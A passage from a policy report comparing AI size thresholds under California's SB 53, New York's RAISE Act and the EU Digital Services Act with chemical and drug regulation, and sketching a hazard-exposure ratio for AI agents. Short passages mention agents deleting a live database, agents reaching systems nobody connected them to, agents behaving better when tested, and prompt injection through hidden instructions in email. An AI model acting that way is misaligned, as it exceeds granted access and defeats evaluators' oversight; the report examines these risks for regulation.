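In July 2025 the bill still defined large developers by compute alone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a further analysis from the committee. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature will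 have to pass them, so the threshold can't be changed quickly if it turns out to be wrong.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, uses California's revenue threshold to identify large developers. It also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to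 Align More Closely with California Law*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The change matters most for a company with high training costs and little revenue. If a start-up raised $2 billion from investors, spent $300 million on computing power to train one model and had no product, the original RAISE Act would have covered it in full. The final version would impose only the lighter duties because the company has no revenue. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the two state laws as a state-led approach in the absence of federal legislation, so no national threshold would cover the company either.

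The table also includes the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. It is the only one of these laws with a threshold based purely on how many people use a product.

| Law | Threshold | What it measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Training compute | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 business users | Businesses with access to the model | Presumption of high market impact, one of seven criteria |
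| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Training compute | Basic disclosures and incident reports |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | $500 million a year | Revenue of the developer and its affiliates | A published safety framework and further duties |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | People in the EU who use a platform or search engine | Risk assessments, yearly audits and data for researchers |

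### ChatGPT and the 45 million threshold

The Digital Services Act threshold of 45 million monthly users is about a tenth of the EU's population. Online services must publish their average monthly users in the EU over six months, and OpenAI does so for ChatGPT's search feature. Search Engine Land reported that this average rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025. It then rose to 120.4 million (2.7 times the threshold) in the six months to September 2025 and 159.1 million (3.5 times) in the six months to March 2026. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, 11 months after the end of the first period in which the average exceeded 45 million.

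The Commission spent much of that time deciding whether ChatGPT was a platform or a search engine, the services the Act covers. This question did not depend on the number of users. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in October 2025 that an assessment had begun (Euronews, 2025), and Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* gave the first quarter of 2026 as the target for finishing it. In February, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the answer was already clear, since the Act defines a search engine as a service that returns results "in any format". *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was still deciding when OpenAI published its spring figure in late April. The Commission eventually decided that ChatGPT was a "hybrid service" that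 qualifies as a search engine.

Press reports give different dates for the start of the new duties. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) gave the end of November, and The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) gave the end of December. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Four months from 31 August is 31 December, so the November date must be a mistake. The error may have come from the Commission, because MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) also gave November when it summarised the official statement that morning.

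The full delay is longer than 11 months because a six-month average lags behind current use. If use grew at a steady rate between the figures of 41.3 million and 120.4 million, it doubled about every four months. Monthly users would then have passed 45 million in about January 2025, and the six-month average would have passed that level in April. Both dates could be off by a month or so.

| Step | Date | Months after the previous step |
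|---|---|---|
| Monthly users pass 45 million | January 2025 (estimate) | – |
| Six-month average passes 45 million | April 2025 (estimate) | 3 |
| OpenAI publishes an average above 45 million | October 2025 | 6 |
| Commission designates ChatGPT | 31 August 2026 | 10 |
| Extra duties apply | About 31 December 2026 | 4 |

The steps add up to about 23 months. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the average number of users for the six months to September 2026 at 185.6 million, so in practice the threshold of 45 million worked like one of more than 185 million. If growth had continued at its early pace of doubling every four months, the number of users would have grown more than fiftyfold in 23 months.

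The Commission could have saved some of this time without a change in the law. The average for the six months to March 2025 was already 92% of the threshold, after almost quadrupling in half a year. If the Commission had started examining ChatGPT's legal status in April 2025 and taken the same ten months, it would have finished in February 2026. A regulator can resolve most questions about who is covered before anyone reaches the threshold, but it needs a reason to start, such as a lower threshold that triggers only the regulator's own preparations.

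Enforcement also takes time after designation. The Commission designated Temu, an online marketplace, in May 2024, opened proceedings five months later and fined it €200 million in May 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). At that pace, a penalty for OpenAI's first failure to assess a risk would come in late 2028, and its agents will presumably have changed many times by then.

### Search users instead of agents

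An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's EU figures include only the use of ChatGPT for search, PYMNTS reported, so none of the 159.1 million people were counted for using an agent. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call those users "only a slice" of the people in the EU who use ChatGPT. The Commission has also counted users of other products by feature. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp based on the 51.7 million people who used Channels, its broadcasting feature, though many more people send messages on the app.

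Codex had 20 million weekly users worldwide, far too few to suggest 45 million monthly users in the EU. It is also presumably neither a platform nor a search engine. The figures would also exclude an agent that runs on OpenAI's models inside another company's product. The number of agents with access to bank accounts or hospital records could have grown a hundredfold in 2026 without making the designation happen any earlier.

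The designation may still reach some agents indirectly. It lets the Commission investigate ChatGPT's functions and "any related system", and it requires OpenAI to assess risks before adding functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ChatGPT's ordinary chat function could count as a related system. If so, an agent that runs inside ChatGPT arguably could too. They add that approved outside researchers will gain a legal right to request data for studying systemic risks, whereas until now researchers have depended on what AI companies chose to share.

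However, the Act covers risks that are a poor match for agents, including the spread of illegal content and effects on minors, elections and mental health. The number of users is a sensible measure of exposure to these risks because the harm reaches people through what they see on the service. User counts help little in judging how many people an agent puts at risk, because an agent can harm people who never used it, for example by deleting a database.

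### Which kind of threshold to use

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts published in June 2025, sorts thresholds by whether they measure the developer (such as its size), the cost of building a model (such as training compute), the model itself (such as its test results), or its impact (such as its number of users). The report concludes that general thresholds based on the developer are mostly undesirable. It considers training compute the most attractive measure of cost, but best combined with other measures. It says thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed impact look promising for safety policy, but warns of practical problems with them.

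Governor Gavin Newsom had convened the group after vetoing an earlier, stricter bill, and SB 53 was meant to put the group's recommendations into practice. But legislators added a threshold based on the developer's revenue, and thresholds based on facts about the developer had the least support in the report. The conflict is limited, because SB 53 still uses compute to identify which models might be dangerous and then uses revenue to determine how much their developers have to do.

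SB 53 also gives the Department of Technology standards for judging the law's thresholds. As far as possible, a developer should know before it starts training whether the law will cover it, the decision should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Compute can meet the first standard because developers plan their training runs, but outsiders may struggle to check the figure. Revenue makes the decision simple because companies already keep accounts of it, but a fast-growing start-up may not know in advance whether it will pass $500 million. The number of users is the hardest to determine in advance and depends heavily on how the company counts them. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the companies' methods.

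### Users and revenue as measures of exposure

A count of users gives every user the same weight, whatever they do with an agent. Under Annex XIII, a bank that runs 1,000 agents with access to customers' accounts counts as one business user, while 1,000 bakeries that ask a chatbot to write their menus count as 1,000. Equal weighting can also mislead within a single product. With Codex, a sixth of OpenAI's active users at outside organisations accounted for most of those organisations' output.

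A developer with relatively few users can still build highly capable models. Anthropic calculated that its online services had well below 45 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to October 2025. It later built Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. Anthropic's user figures also understate how widely its models are used, because other companies build them into their products. A regulator that looked only at user counts would have started with ChatGPT and might never have examined Anthropic.

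Revenue depends on price as well as use. A developer that sells a billion agent tasks a year at 60 cents each earns $600 million and counts as large under SB 53. If competition then lowers the price to 20 cents and the number of tasks doubles, revenue falls to $400 million. The stricter duties no longer apply to the developer the following year, although its agents are doing twice as many tasks. A developer that gives away an open-weight model may earn nothing from it, however many people run it.

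Small companies can also pose large risks. In SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that it may then need to pass another law. Toner's observation that the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling suggests that this could happen soon. A model that needed 10^26 operations when legislators chose that figure may be matched a few years later by one that needs far fewer. The newer model's developer would then fall below the compute threshold, so its revenue would not matter.

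SB 53 also leaves out companies that build agents on someone else's model and train none of their own. These companies are not frontier developers, even if they have millions of customers and billions in revenue. A threshold based on who trained the model does not cover the precautions that Cursor's developer and Railway could have taken at PocketOS.

### Size and the ability to comply

The best defence of revenue thresholds is that they are meant to measure a company's ability to pay for safety duties, not the danger it poses. Verfassungsblog cites estimates of what it costs a single large platform to comply with the Digital Services Act. They range from $150 million, from a research centre linked to the technology industry, to €260 million a year, from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, and even the lower figure would bankrupt most start-ups.

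The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, offers some evidence of what happens when a law makes no allowance for company size. After it took effect, profits fell by 12.1% at small IT firms and by 4.6% at large ones, according to a University of Oxford study cited by Verfassungsblog. Market concentration also increased. Heavy duties for every AI developer could similarly leave the market to the few companies that already dominate it, which would make any mistake in one of their models more widespread.

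This is a good argument for exempting small companies from expensive duties, but a weaker one for exempting them from cheap ones. A developer with 20 employees may be unable to afford a yearly independent audit, but it can list the agents that can delete customers' data. SB 53 partly reflects this distinction by requiring even small frontier developers to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about their models. Its reason for exempting them from defining capability thresholds is less clear, since a company that could afford 10^26 operations can presumably afford to write down which test results would worry it. Running the tests is more expensive, but a state could pay for them or run them itself.

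If a small company's agent is dangerous enough, the company should not be allowed to keep operating it just because it cannot afford to comply with the rules. Similarly, a small airline should not be allowed to fly aircraft it cannot afford to maintain. For moderate risks, a regulator could offer the company help, more time or a simpler way to comply, while still refusing to let it release a model that could cause a catastrophe.

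### Silicon Valley Bank

Banks had size thresholds long before AI companies did, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows how such thresholds can lag behind a fast-growing company. The bank's parent company had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019, $115 billion a year later and $211 billion at the end of 2021. Stricter federal rules applied from $100 billion, but because assets were measured as an average over four quarters, the company did not cross the threshold until the first half of 2021. It then had a transition period before some of the rules took effect. The bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that the company would not have faced its first stress test under those rules until 2024.

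The bank might have collapsed anyway. Its managers had left it badly exposed to rising interest rates, and supervisors who noticed problems were slow to make them fix anything. Stress tests at the time focused on recessions in which interest rates fell, so an earlier test could have missed the danger. But the case shows that a threshold can work exactly as written and still leave a company under rules designed for a much smaller one.

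Legislators have reasons to use averages and phase-in periods. Without an average, a single large deposit could push a bank over a threshold, and a week of popularity could do the same to an app. A service near the threshold could keep moving in and out of the rules. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, exceeded the threshold by only 1.6 million users. Services can also lose their designation, as the adult site Stripchat did after its user numbers fell.

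These delays do little harm when growth is slow. With steady growth, a six-month average trails current use by about three months. Between the first and second reporting periods of 2026, ChatGPT search grew at a rate that would double its users in a little over two years, so three months added about 8%. In 2025, when its users were doubling every four months, three months added almost 70%. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so its delay can be even longer. A developer that earned $200 million in 2026 and passed $500 million in February 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028.

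A law could keep the average for ordinary cases and switch to the latest month when a service is growing quickly. For ChatGPT, this would have cut only about three of the 23 months, and more frequent reports would have cut several more. Phase-in periods could also vary by duty. A company may need months to hire an auditor and prepare for an audit, but it can report its latest count of agents and their permissions to a regulator within days of crossing the threshold.

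## How chemical regulation combines hazard and exposure

SB 53 bases a developer's duties on compute and revenue, which don't measure what its agents could damage, so those duties stay the same when the agents gain access to bank accounts. Chemical regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A mild substance used in every kitchen and a deadly one used in a few factories both need rules, but regulating by quantity alone would direct nearly all the attention to the mild one. The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), uses quantity to decide how much a company must find out about a substance, and then requires a comparison of hazard and exposure.

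### Data requirements that grow with tonnage

A company that makes or imports a substance in the EU generally has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) once the quantity reaches one tonne a year. The registration describes the substance's properties and dangers. According to HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the company must submit more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, in addition to the data required at lower quantities.

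| Yearly quantity | Examples of what the company must add |
|---|---|
| 1 tonne | Physical properties, skin irritation, short-term toxicity to water fleas |
| 10 tonnes | A 28-day toxicity study in animals, short-term toxicity to fish, a chemical safety report |
| 100 tonnes | A 90-day toxicity study, effects on unborn offspring, build-up in fish |
| 1,000 tonnes | Fuller studies of reproduction, sometimes a cancer study |

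A company can run the tests for the two lower bands on its own initiative. It must send ECHA a proposal before running the longer tests, according to *The Registration Process*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority.

When a substance reaches a higher tonnage band, the company has to learn more about it, but the substance isn't restricted. This response is mild enough to justify a crude indicator. Tonnage is easy to measure and gives a rough idea of how many people might come into contact with the substance. A company that sells 1,000 tonnes a year can also presumably afford the tests.

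REACH counts each company's tonnage separately. If nine importers each bring in 900 kilograms of the same substance, none of the importers has to register it, even though 8.1 tonnes reach the market. A rule that counted each customer's agents separately would have the same gap, since thousands of companies could each run a small number of agents on the same model.

Companies can also skip some data requirements where exposure is absent or negligible, according to Concawe (2025), a research body for European oil refiners. ECHA introduced this idea in its 2011 guidance but gave no numbers, so companies and regulators had to argue about what counts as negligible.

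### The risk characterisation ratio

From 10 tonnes, a company that registers a hazardous substance must estimate how much of it will reach people and the environment. It then calculates the risk characterisation ratio:

ratio = expected exposure / level thought safe

Suppose a factory releases 3 kilograms of a solvent a day into a river that carries 500 million litres a day. The expected concentration is 6 micrograms per litre. The company has run two long-term tests on different organisms, and neither showed any harm at 100 micrograms per litre. But rivers contain many species that nobody has tested, so the company divides 100 by a safety factor of 50, which gives a safe level of 2 micrograms per litre. The ratio of the expected concentration to the safe level is 6 / 2 = 3.

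A ratio below 1 counts as safe. EcoShape's *PEC PNEC approach* (2020) gives a rough scale, taken from EU guidance, for higher ratios. Between 1 and 10 the concern is fairly low, between 10 and 100 regulators need more data, and above 100 the company should have to reduce the risk.

If the factory installed equipment that removed 80% of the solvent, the ratio would fall to 0.6. A third long-term test could also lower the ratio to 0.6 without any change to the river. If that test also showed no harm at 100 micrograms, the usual safety factor would fall from 50 to 10, which would raise the safe level to 10 micrograms. Lowering the factor as evidence improves is reasonable because part of it allows for what isn't yet known, and doing so gives companies a reason to pay for better evidence. Capability thresholds rarely work this way, but a developer with little evidence about its agent could be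 required to assume a higher failure rate until it had tested more.

EBRC's *Industrial Chemicals*, a page by a consultancy that does this work, explains that a company whose first ratio exceeds 1 can also usually lower its exposure estimate by using less cautious assumptions or a more realistic model. The correction may be fair, but the company chooses the assumptions and benefits when the ratio falls below 1.

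### Hazards that lower the tonnage threshold

A very hazardous substance can do harm in small amounts, so REACH sometimes requires more data even at low tonnage. At 1 to 10 tonnes, a company can often register a substance that was on the market before REACH with little more than data on its physical properties. According to ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017), the company must instead submit the full set of data for that band if the substance probably causes cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm, or if it probably persists and builds up in living things. The same applies to a substance with a milder predicted hazard if people use it widely, for instance in consumer products.

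The timetable for registering older substances followed the same principle. According to the Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance's *What applies after 31.5.2018*, the deadline was 30 November 2010 for most substances at 1,000 tonnes a year or more, for some that are very toxic to aquatic life at 100 tonnes or more, and for known causes of cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm at one tonne or more. Companies had until 31 May 2018 to register an ordinary substance at one tonne. The EU can also ban a substance, or require permission for its use, at any tonnage.

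Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but can apply for a simpler review if it plans to make only a small amount. In 1995 the EPA raised the limit for this exemption from 1,000 to 10,000 kilograms a year. The EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) excluded certain toxic chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, along with the whole PFAS family, often called "forever chemicals", from the exemption in any quantity. Similarly, a single AI agent able to alter the training of later models could be enough to require human review.

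### Testing because many people are exposed

American law also lets the EPA require tests on a new chemical because of how many people it will reach, even if nothing suggests that the chemical is dangerous. The agency usually receives few test results for a new chemical, so it often predicts the chemical's effects from those of structurally similar chemicals. According to EPA's *Exposure-Based Policy under Section 5 of TSCA*, one purpose of the tests is to confirm or refute a prediction of low risk.

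The 1988 policy applies to new chemicals expected to be produced at a rate of at least 100,000 kilograms a year, and it sets further criteria for exposure and release. A chemical meets one criterion if more than 1,000 workers are exposed to it at any dose, and the threshold falls to 100 workers if each inhales more than 10 milligrams a day. A chemical in a consumer product meets a criterion if exposure is likely, regardless of the number of customers.

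A regulator could adapt this to agents by ordering new tests for any widely used agent, even one that did well in evaluations before release. The threshold could be 1,000 agents if they only read files and 100 if they can change files.

The EPA has separate criteria for chemicals already on the market. EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Rules* gives a production threshold of one million pounds a year, combined with either a large release or exposure of 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the public. The agency published these numbers in 1993, after a court sent back one of its testing rules and told it to explain its criteria. Vague terms in AI thresholds, such as the "many" critical systems in OpenAI's definition of Critical, might also need to be defined with numbers if a government enforced them.

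### Notice before a significant new use

A chemical that is safe inside sealed equipment may be dangerous as a spray. The EPA can therefore issue a significant new use rule, which names uses that a company may not begin without giving the agency at least 90 days' notice. The agency can use that time to evaluate the use and, if necessary, limit or prohibit it, according to the EPA's *Filing a Significant New Use Notice (SNUN) under TSCA*. The EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2025) applied such rules to a group of chemicals already under EPA orders, which bind only the companies that receive them. The rules cover every other company that wants to make or process the chemicals.

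Until 2016, a company could start when the review period ended unless the EPA had found an unreasonable risk. Congress changed the law that year, and the agency must now decide on every notice before the company may start. If the agency misses the deadline, the company usually gets its fee back but still has to wait.

A similar rule for agents could apply when a customer gives an already tested model a new and more dangerous job. It might require a company to notify a regulator before using any agent to prescribe medicines, control parts of a power grid or move money out of other people's accounts.

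The list would have to be short, because the EPA reviews somewhat more than a thousand new-chemical notices a year, whereas Stein counted over 177,000 agent tools created in about 16 months. Ninety days is also a long time in software, although a hospital that wants an agent to prescribe drugs probably needs that long to prepare anyway. A company can file a notice only if it knows that the use has changed. PocketOS would not have filed one, because it thought its agent was doing routine work.

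### How PFAS escaped

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that break down extremely slowly because their carbon-fluorine bonds are so stable. About 10,000 exist, and companies have made them since the 1940s for products such as non-stick pans, rainwear and firefighting foam. Studies in the past decade have linked exposure to cancer and reduced fertility, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). Weizman (2026) reports in *Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050* that a European Commission study estimated the pollution would cost Europe €440 billion or more by mid-century.

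Tonnage is a poor guide to this danger because it measures a year's production, while the harm depends on how much has built up. If a substance enters the environment at a steady rate, the amount there eventually levels off at

stock = yearly release × half-life in years / 0.69

If 100 tonnes a year of a substance with a half-life of one month are released, the amount in the environment levels off at about 12 tonnes. A company that releases 0.9 tonnes a year of a substance that never breaks down stays below REACH's lowest band, but the amount in the environment passes 12 tonnes in the fourteenth year and continues to grow.

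Agents' permissions can build up in the same way. If a company issues ten credentials a month and none expire, it has 240 after two years. If it issued 100 a month and each expired after a week, it would have about 23 at any time. A trigger should therefore count all the credentials that still work, not just new ones.

REACH also requires much of the relevant evidence only at high tonnage. A test for build-up in fish, for example, is normally required only from 100 tonnes. Joëlle Elvinger, who led the auditors' work, said that many PFAS are on the market without hazard data partly because companies owe full test results only above 1,000 tonnes (Klatt, 2026, *PFAS*). Glüge (2023) counted at least 531 PFAS registered in the EU by September 2021, of which only 177 had full registrations. The available data were insufficient to identify which of them were persistent, accumulating and toxic. The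 auditors concluded that the EU's principle of "no data, no market" is largely theoretical for PFAS.

Most of the data come from producers, which have an interest in keeping their products on the market. *Unintentional role of regulation in regrettable substitution case of PFAS* reports that industry data pointed to possible risks as early as the 1960s, although the industry assumed until around 2000 that PFAS were inert. REACH took effect only in 2007, so its tonnage bands cannot explain what happened in those decades. But REACH still relies on producers for evidence, and a third of EU countries told the auditors that they had made no targeted checks on PFAS between 2020 and 2025.

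Regulators are slow even once they suspect a substance. Elvinger said a hazard assessment takes six years on average and a restriction another five. An eleven-year process ending in the year of the audit would have started in 2015, when no company sold an agent built on a large language model. The delay also gives producers time to prepare a replacement, often another PFAS that may be just as harmful, which the auditors call regrettable substitution. A developer could respond in the same way to a rule that named a particular AI model, by releasing a successor under a new name.

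The remedy is to regulate the whole group. The European Parliament's research service agrees that dealing with PFAS one by one is impractical because there are thousands of them (EPRS, 2026). But a broad rule takes a long time to write. According to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026), five countries announced in July 2021 that they planned to restrict all PFAS, and ECHA's scientific evaluation ended on 19 November 2026. Legislation is expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). Huppe (2026) reports in *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’* that the EU has begun no other PFAS restriction since the countries submitted their proposal.

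The audit is strong evidence that the process was slow, but it cannot show that a faster ban would have been worth the cost, because the auditors didn't examine the economic effects of restrictions. It does show that limits can fail even when everyone obeys them. The EU sets maximum levels of PFAS for certain foods as a compromise between health and supply. The auditors calculated that a person who ate just 7 grams of anchovies with the maximum legal level could exceed the tolerable weekly intake.

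### A ratio for agents

The chemical method needs only small changes to fit agents:

expected yearly harm = S × a × f × h

S is the number of sessions a year, and a is the share in which the agent has power over live systems. In that share of sessions, f is the failure rate and h is the average harm per failure. S and a describe exposure, while f and h describe hazard. A developer or its customers could get S from usage telemetry and a from a list of credentials, but f and h would have to come from tests and incident reports. Mehta's formula for effective compute-at-risk also multiplies hazard by exposure, but the result is a relative score. The result here is an amount of money.

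The table applies the formula to two imaginary products, with illustrative numbers.

| | Coding agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a year (S) | 200 million | 1 million |
| Share with power over live systems (a) | 2% | 60% |
| Failure rate in those sessions (f) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Harm per failure (h) | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected failures a year | 40 | 30 |
| Expected harm a year | $0.8 million | $6 million |

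The payments agent has 1/200 as many sessions as the coding agent but 7.5 times the expected harm. The coding agent would probably cross a threshold based on the number of users first.

To get a ratio like the one in REACH, a regulator would divide the expected harm by the amount it would tolerate. If that amount were $2 million a year for each product, the coding agent would score 0.4 and the payments agent 3. Halving the payments agent's failure rate might require a better model and would lower its ratio only to 1.5, which is still too high. If its customers reduced the share of sessions with power over live systems from 60% to 15%, the ratio would fall to 0.75, and they could probably do that within days.

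The failure rate is the hardest of the four to know. Suppose the payments agent is new and has had 30,000 sessions with power over live systems without a failure. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, which would make the ratio 6. This upper limit would serve the same purpose as the safety factor for the river. The developer would need about 180,000 sessions in total without a failure to bring the ratio down to 1, or a little over three and a half months of use.

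The failure rate must also come from sessions in which agents have power over live systems. If companies give agents that power for their hardest tasks, an average over all sessions will make the agents look safer than they are. The average harm can also mislead, because ordinary incidents are weak evidence about rare catastrophes. For agents that could cause a catastrophe, the regulator would need a trigger based on hazard alone, much as REACH treats carcinogens more strictly at one tonne.

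### Where agents differ from chemicals

Unlike a solvent, an AI agent might behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, so a failure rate measured before release could be too low. An agent can also look for ways to reach more systems, which a solvent cannot do. In July, OpenAI's agents reached systems that nobody had connected them to. The share of sessions with power over live systems therefore depends partly on what the agents do.

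Chemical safety reports mostly deal with ordinary use and accidents. People also attack agents deliberately, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the agent will read. Suppose attackers target one in every 1,000 of the payments agent's live sessions and succeed one time in ten. These attacks add one failure per 10,000 sessions, which is twice the ordinary rate, so the total failure rate triples and the ratio rises from 3 to 9. The number of attacks would probably rise as more agents gained access to money, so harm could grow faster than use, whereas doubling the release into the river only doubles the ratio.

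An old study of benzene's toxicity still applies because the molecule has not changed, but an update can change an AI agent overnight, in every session at once. A company that alters a molecule has a new substance, which it must register separately, whereas a developer can alter a model and keep the product's name, customers and good record. Each new version restarts the count of clean sessions, so frequent updates could make it impossible to collect 180,000 of them before the next update.

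The most serious difference is that nobody has agreed on a safe level of exposure to AI agents. Unlike the safe level in the river, which came from experiments, the $2 million figure was made up. A regulator could choose such a figure, but that would be a political decision about how much harm to accept and who should bear it.

Chemical regulators sometimes cannot establish a safe dose either, and ECHA has a separate guide for such substances. For PFAS, ECHA's risk committee found that the danger increases with continued use as the chemicals build up. It therefore recommended a near-total ban after 18 months, according to White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward*. The EU aims to phase out all PFAS except where their use is essential.

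A regulator could apply the same test to agents by asking whether a task really needs an agent with power over a live system. This would not require first agreeing on a tolerable level of harm, but people would still disagree about what is essential. The five countries that proposed the PFAS ban wanted many exemptions for particular uses, while the risk committee wanted very few.

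## How medicines are watched after approval

Medicines regulators approve a drug based on trials, then keep collecting evidence from the patients who take it. This second stage, called pharmacovigilance, gives them a routine for moving from a vague suspicion about a drug to a warning or a withdrawal. The routine can be slow and has missed serious harms, but most proposals for AI agents have no equivalent.

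### Why trials miss rare harms

A company usually tests a new drug on a few thousand people before approval. Suppose the drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The chance that a trial of 3,000 patients includes at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 26%

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 people who take it. About three in four trials of 3,000 people would find no cases. By the rule of three, a trial with no cases shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If five million people then took the drug, about 500 of them would suffer liver failure.

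Trials can miss common harms as well. If 0.5% of patients would have a heart attack within a year without the drug and the drug doubles that to 1%, a trial needs about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many trials are smaller or end after a few months, and trials often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses. Agent evaluations have a similar gap, because they cover few of the tools and permissions that customers will add.

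### From reports to a signal

Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients can report suspected reactions to the regulator. Britain's system, the Yellow Card scheme, dates from 1964, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects. Nobody has to prove the drug was responsible, so the reports include many coincidences. Because the reports also leave out everyone who took the drug without trouble, analysts can't use them to work out how often a reaction occurs.

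Analysts can still compare one drug's reports with those for other drugs. Britain's medicines regulator uses the proportional reporting ratio for this, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. The table shows an invented example.

| | Reports of liver failure | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
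| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 | 200,000 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 2% / 0.5% = 4

In *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, a result counts as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic, which grows as chance becomes a less likely explanation, is at least 4. The 95% confidence interval must also lie entirely above 1. The painkiller easily meets these criteria, with a chi-squared of about 44 and an interval from 2.6 to 6.2. The cut-offs are conventions, and *Therapeutic class-specific signal detection of bradycardia associated with propranolol hydrochloride*, which looked for slow heartbeats among users of a heart drug, required a ratio of 3 instead of 2.

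A ratio of 4 means that liver failure makes up four times as large a share of the painkiller's reports as of other drugs' reports, not that the painkiller quadruples the risk of liver failure. If a news story led doctors to send in 3,000 more reports about the painkiller, all of stomach pain, liver failure's share would drop from 20 in 1,000 reports to 20 in 4,000. The ratio would fall to 1 and the signal would vanish, though the drug would be just as dangerous.

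Because the ratio is easily distorted, regulators respond mildly to a signal. Staff read the individual reports and decide whether the question needs a proper study.

The same calculation could work for agents, and it doesn't require knowing how many people use each one. A regulator could compare the share of one agent's incident reports that involve deleted live data with the share for other agents. It would have to compare agents that do similar work, since an agent that manages databases will delete live data more often than one that books meetings.

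### Sentinel

To confirm a signal, researchers have to count the patients who took the drug and came to no harm. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can do this through Sentinel, a system that Congress ordered in 2007. Insurers and hospital groups, rather than the FDA, keep the health records on their own computers in a common format.

When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to these organisations. Each one runs the program on its own records, checks the output and returns summary counts without patients' names. The centre then combines the counts. If the diagnosis codes look unreliable, the organisations can check a sample against the full medical charts.

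An early test concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010. The agency soon received many more reports of serious bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, the older alternative. But doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, and may have seldom reported it. In 2012 the FDA used Sentinel's pilot version and found that new users of dabigatran did not seem to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older Americans found more bleeding in the stomach and gut with dabigatran than with warfarin, but fewer strokes, brain haemorrhages and deaths. The 2012 analysis was incomplete, but it was still a better guide than the number of reports.

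An AI regulator that cannot hold usage data could work in the same way, with each company returning only a number. It could ask every large developer how many sessions last month let an agent delete data from a live system without a person's approval. It could then ask their business customers how often they had to restore data afterwards, since a developer's own records usually end with the session.

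Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers had no way to check answers against the original records and no common format across companies, both of which Sentinel has. Without a common format, OpenAI and Anthropic might mean quite different things by a "session". Patients who change insurer can disappear from Sentinel's data, much as users who switch between models can disappear from usage telemetry.

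### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. Merck sold it as a drug that should relieve arthritis with less damage to the stomach. In November 2000, Merck's VIGOR trial of 8,076 patients confirmed this. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. But 0.4% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients.

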